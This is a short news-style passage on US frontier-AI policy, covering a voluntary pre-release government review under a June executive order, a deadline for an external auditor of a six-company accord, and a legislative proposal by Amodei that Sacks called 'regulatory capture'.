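Trump's June order remains the basis for government review of frontier models before release, and the review is still formally voluntary. The administration has recently focused on the accord. Officials from its AI task force met the six signatory companies and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline lets outsiders check at least one of the September promises.

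Congress has not made either arrangement law. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The wait would be about as long as the review window in the May draft, but it would directly slow the development of new models, whereas the May draft would mainly have delayed their release.
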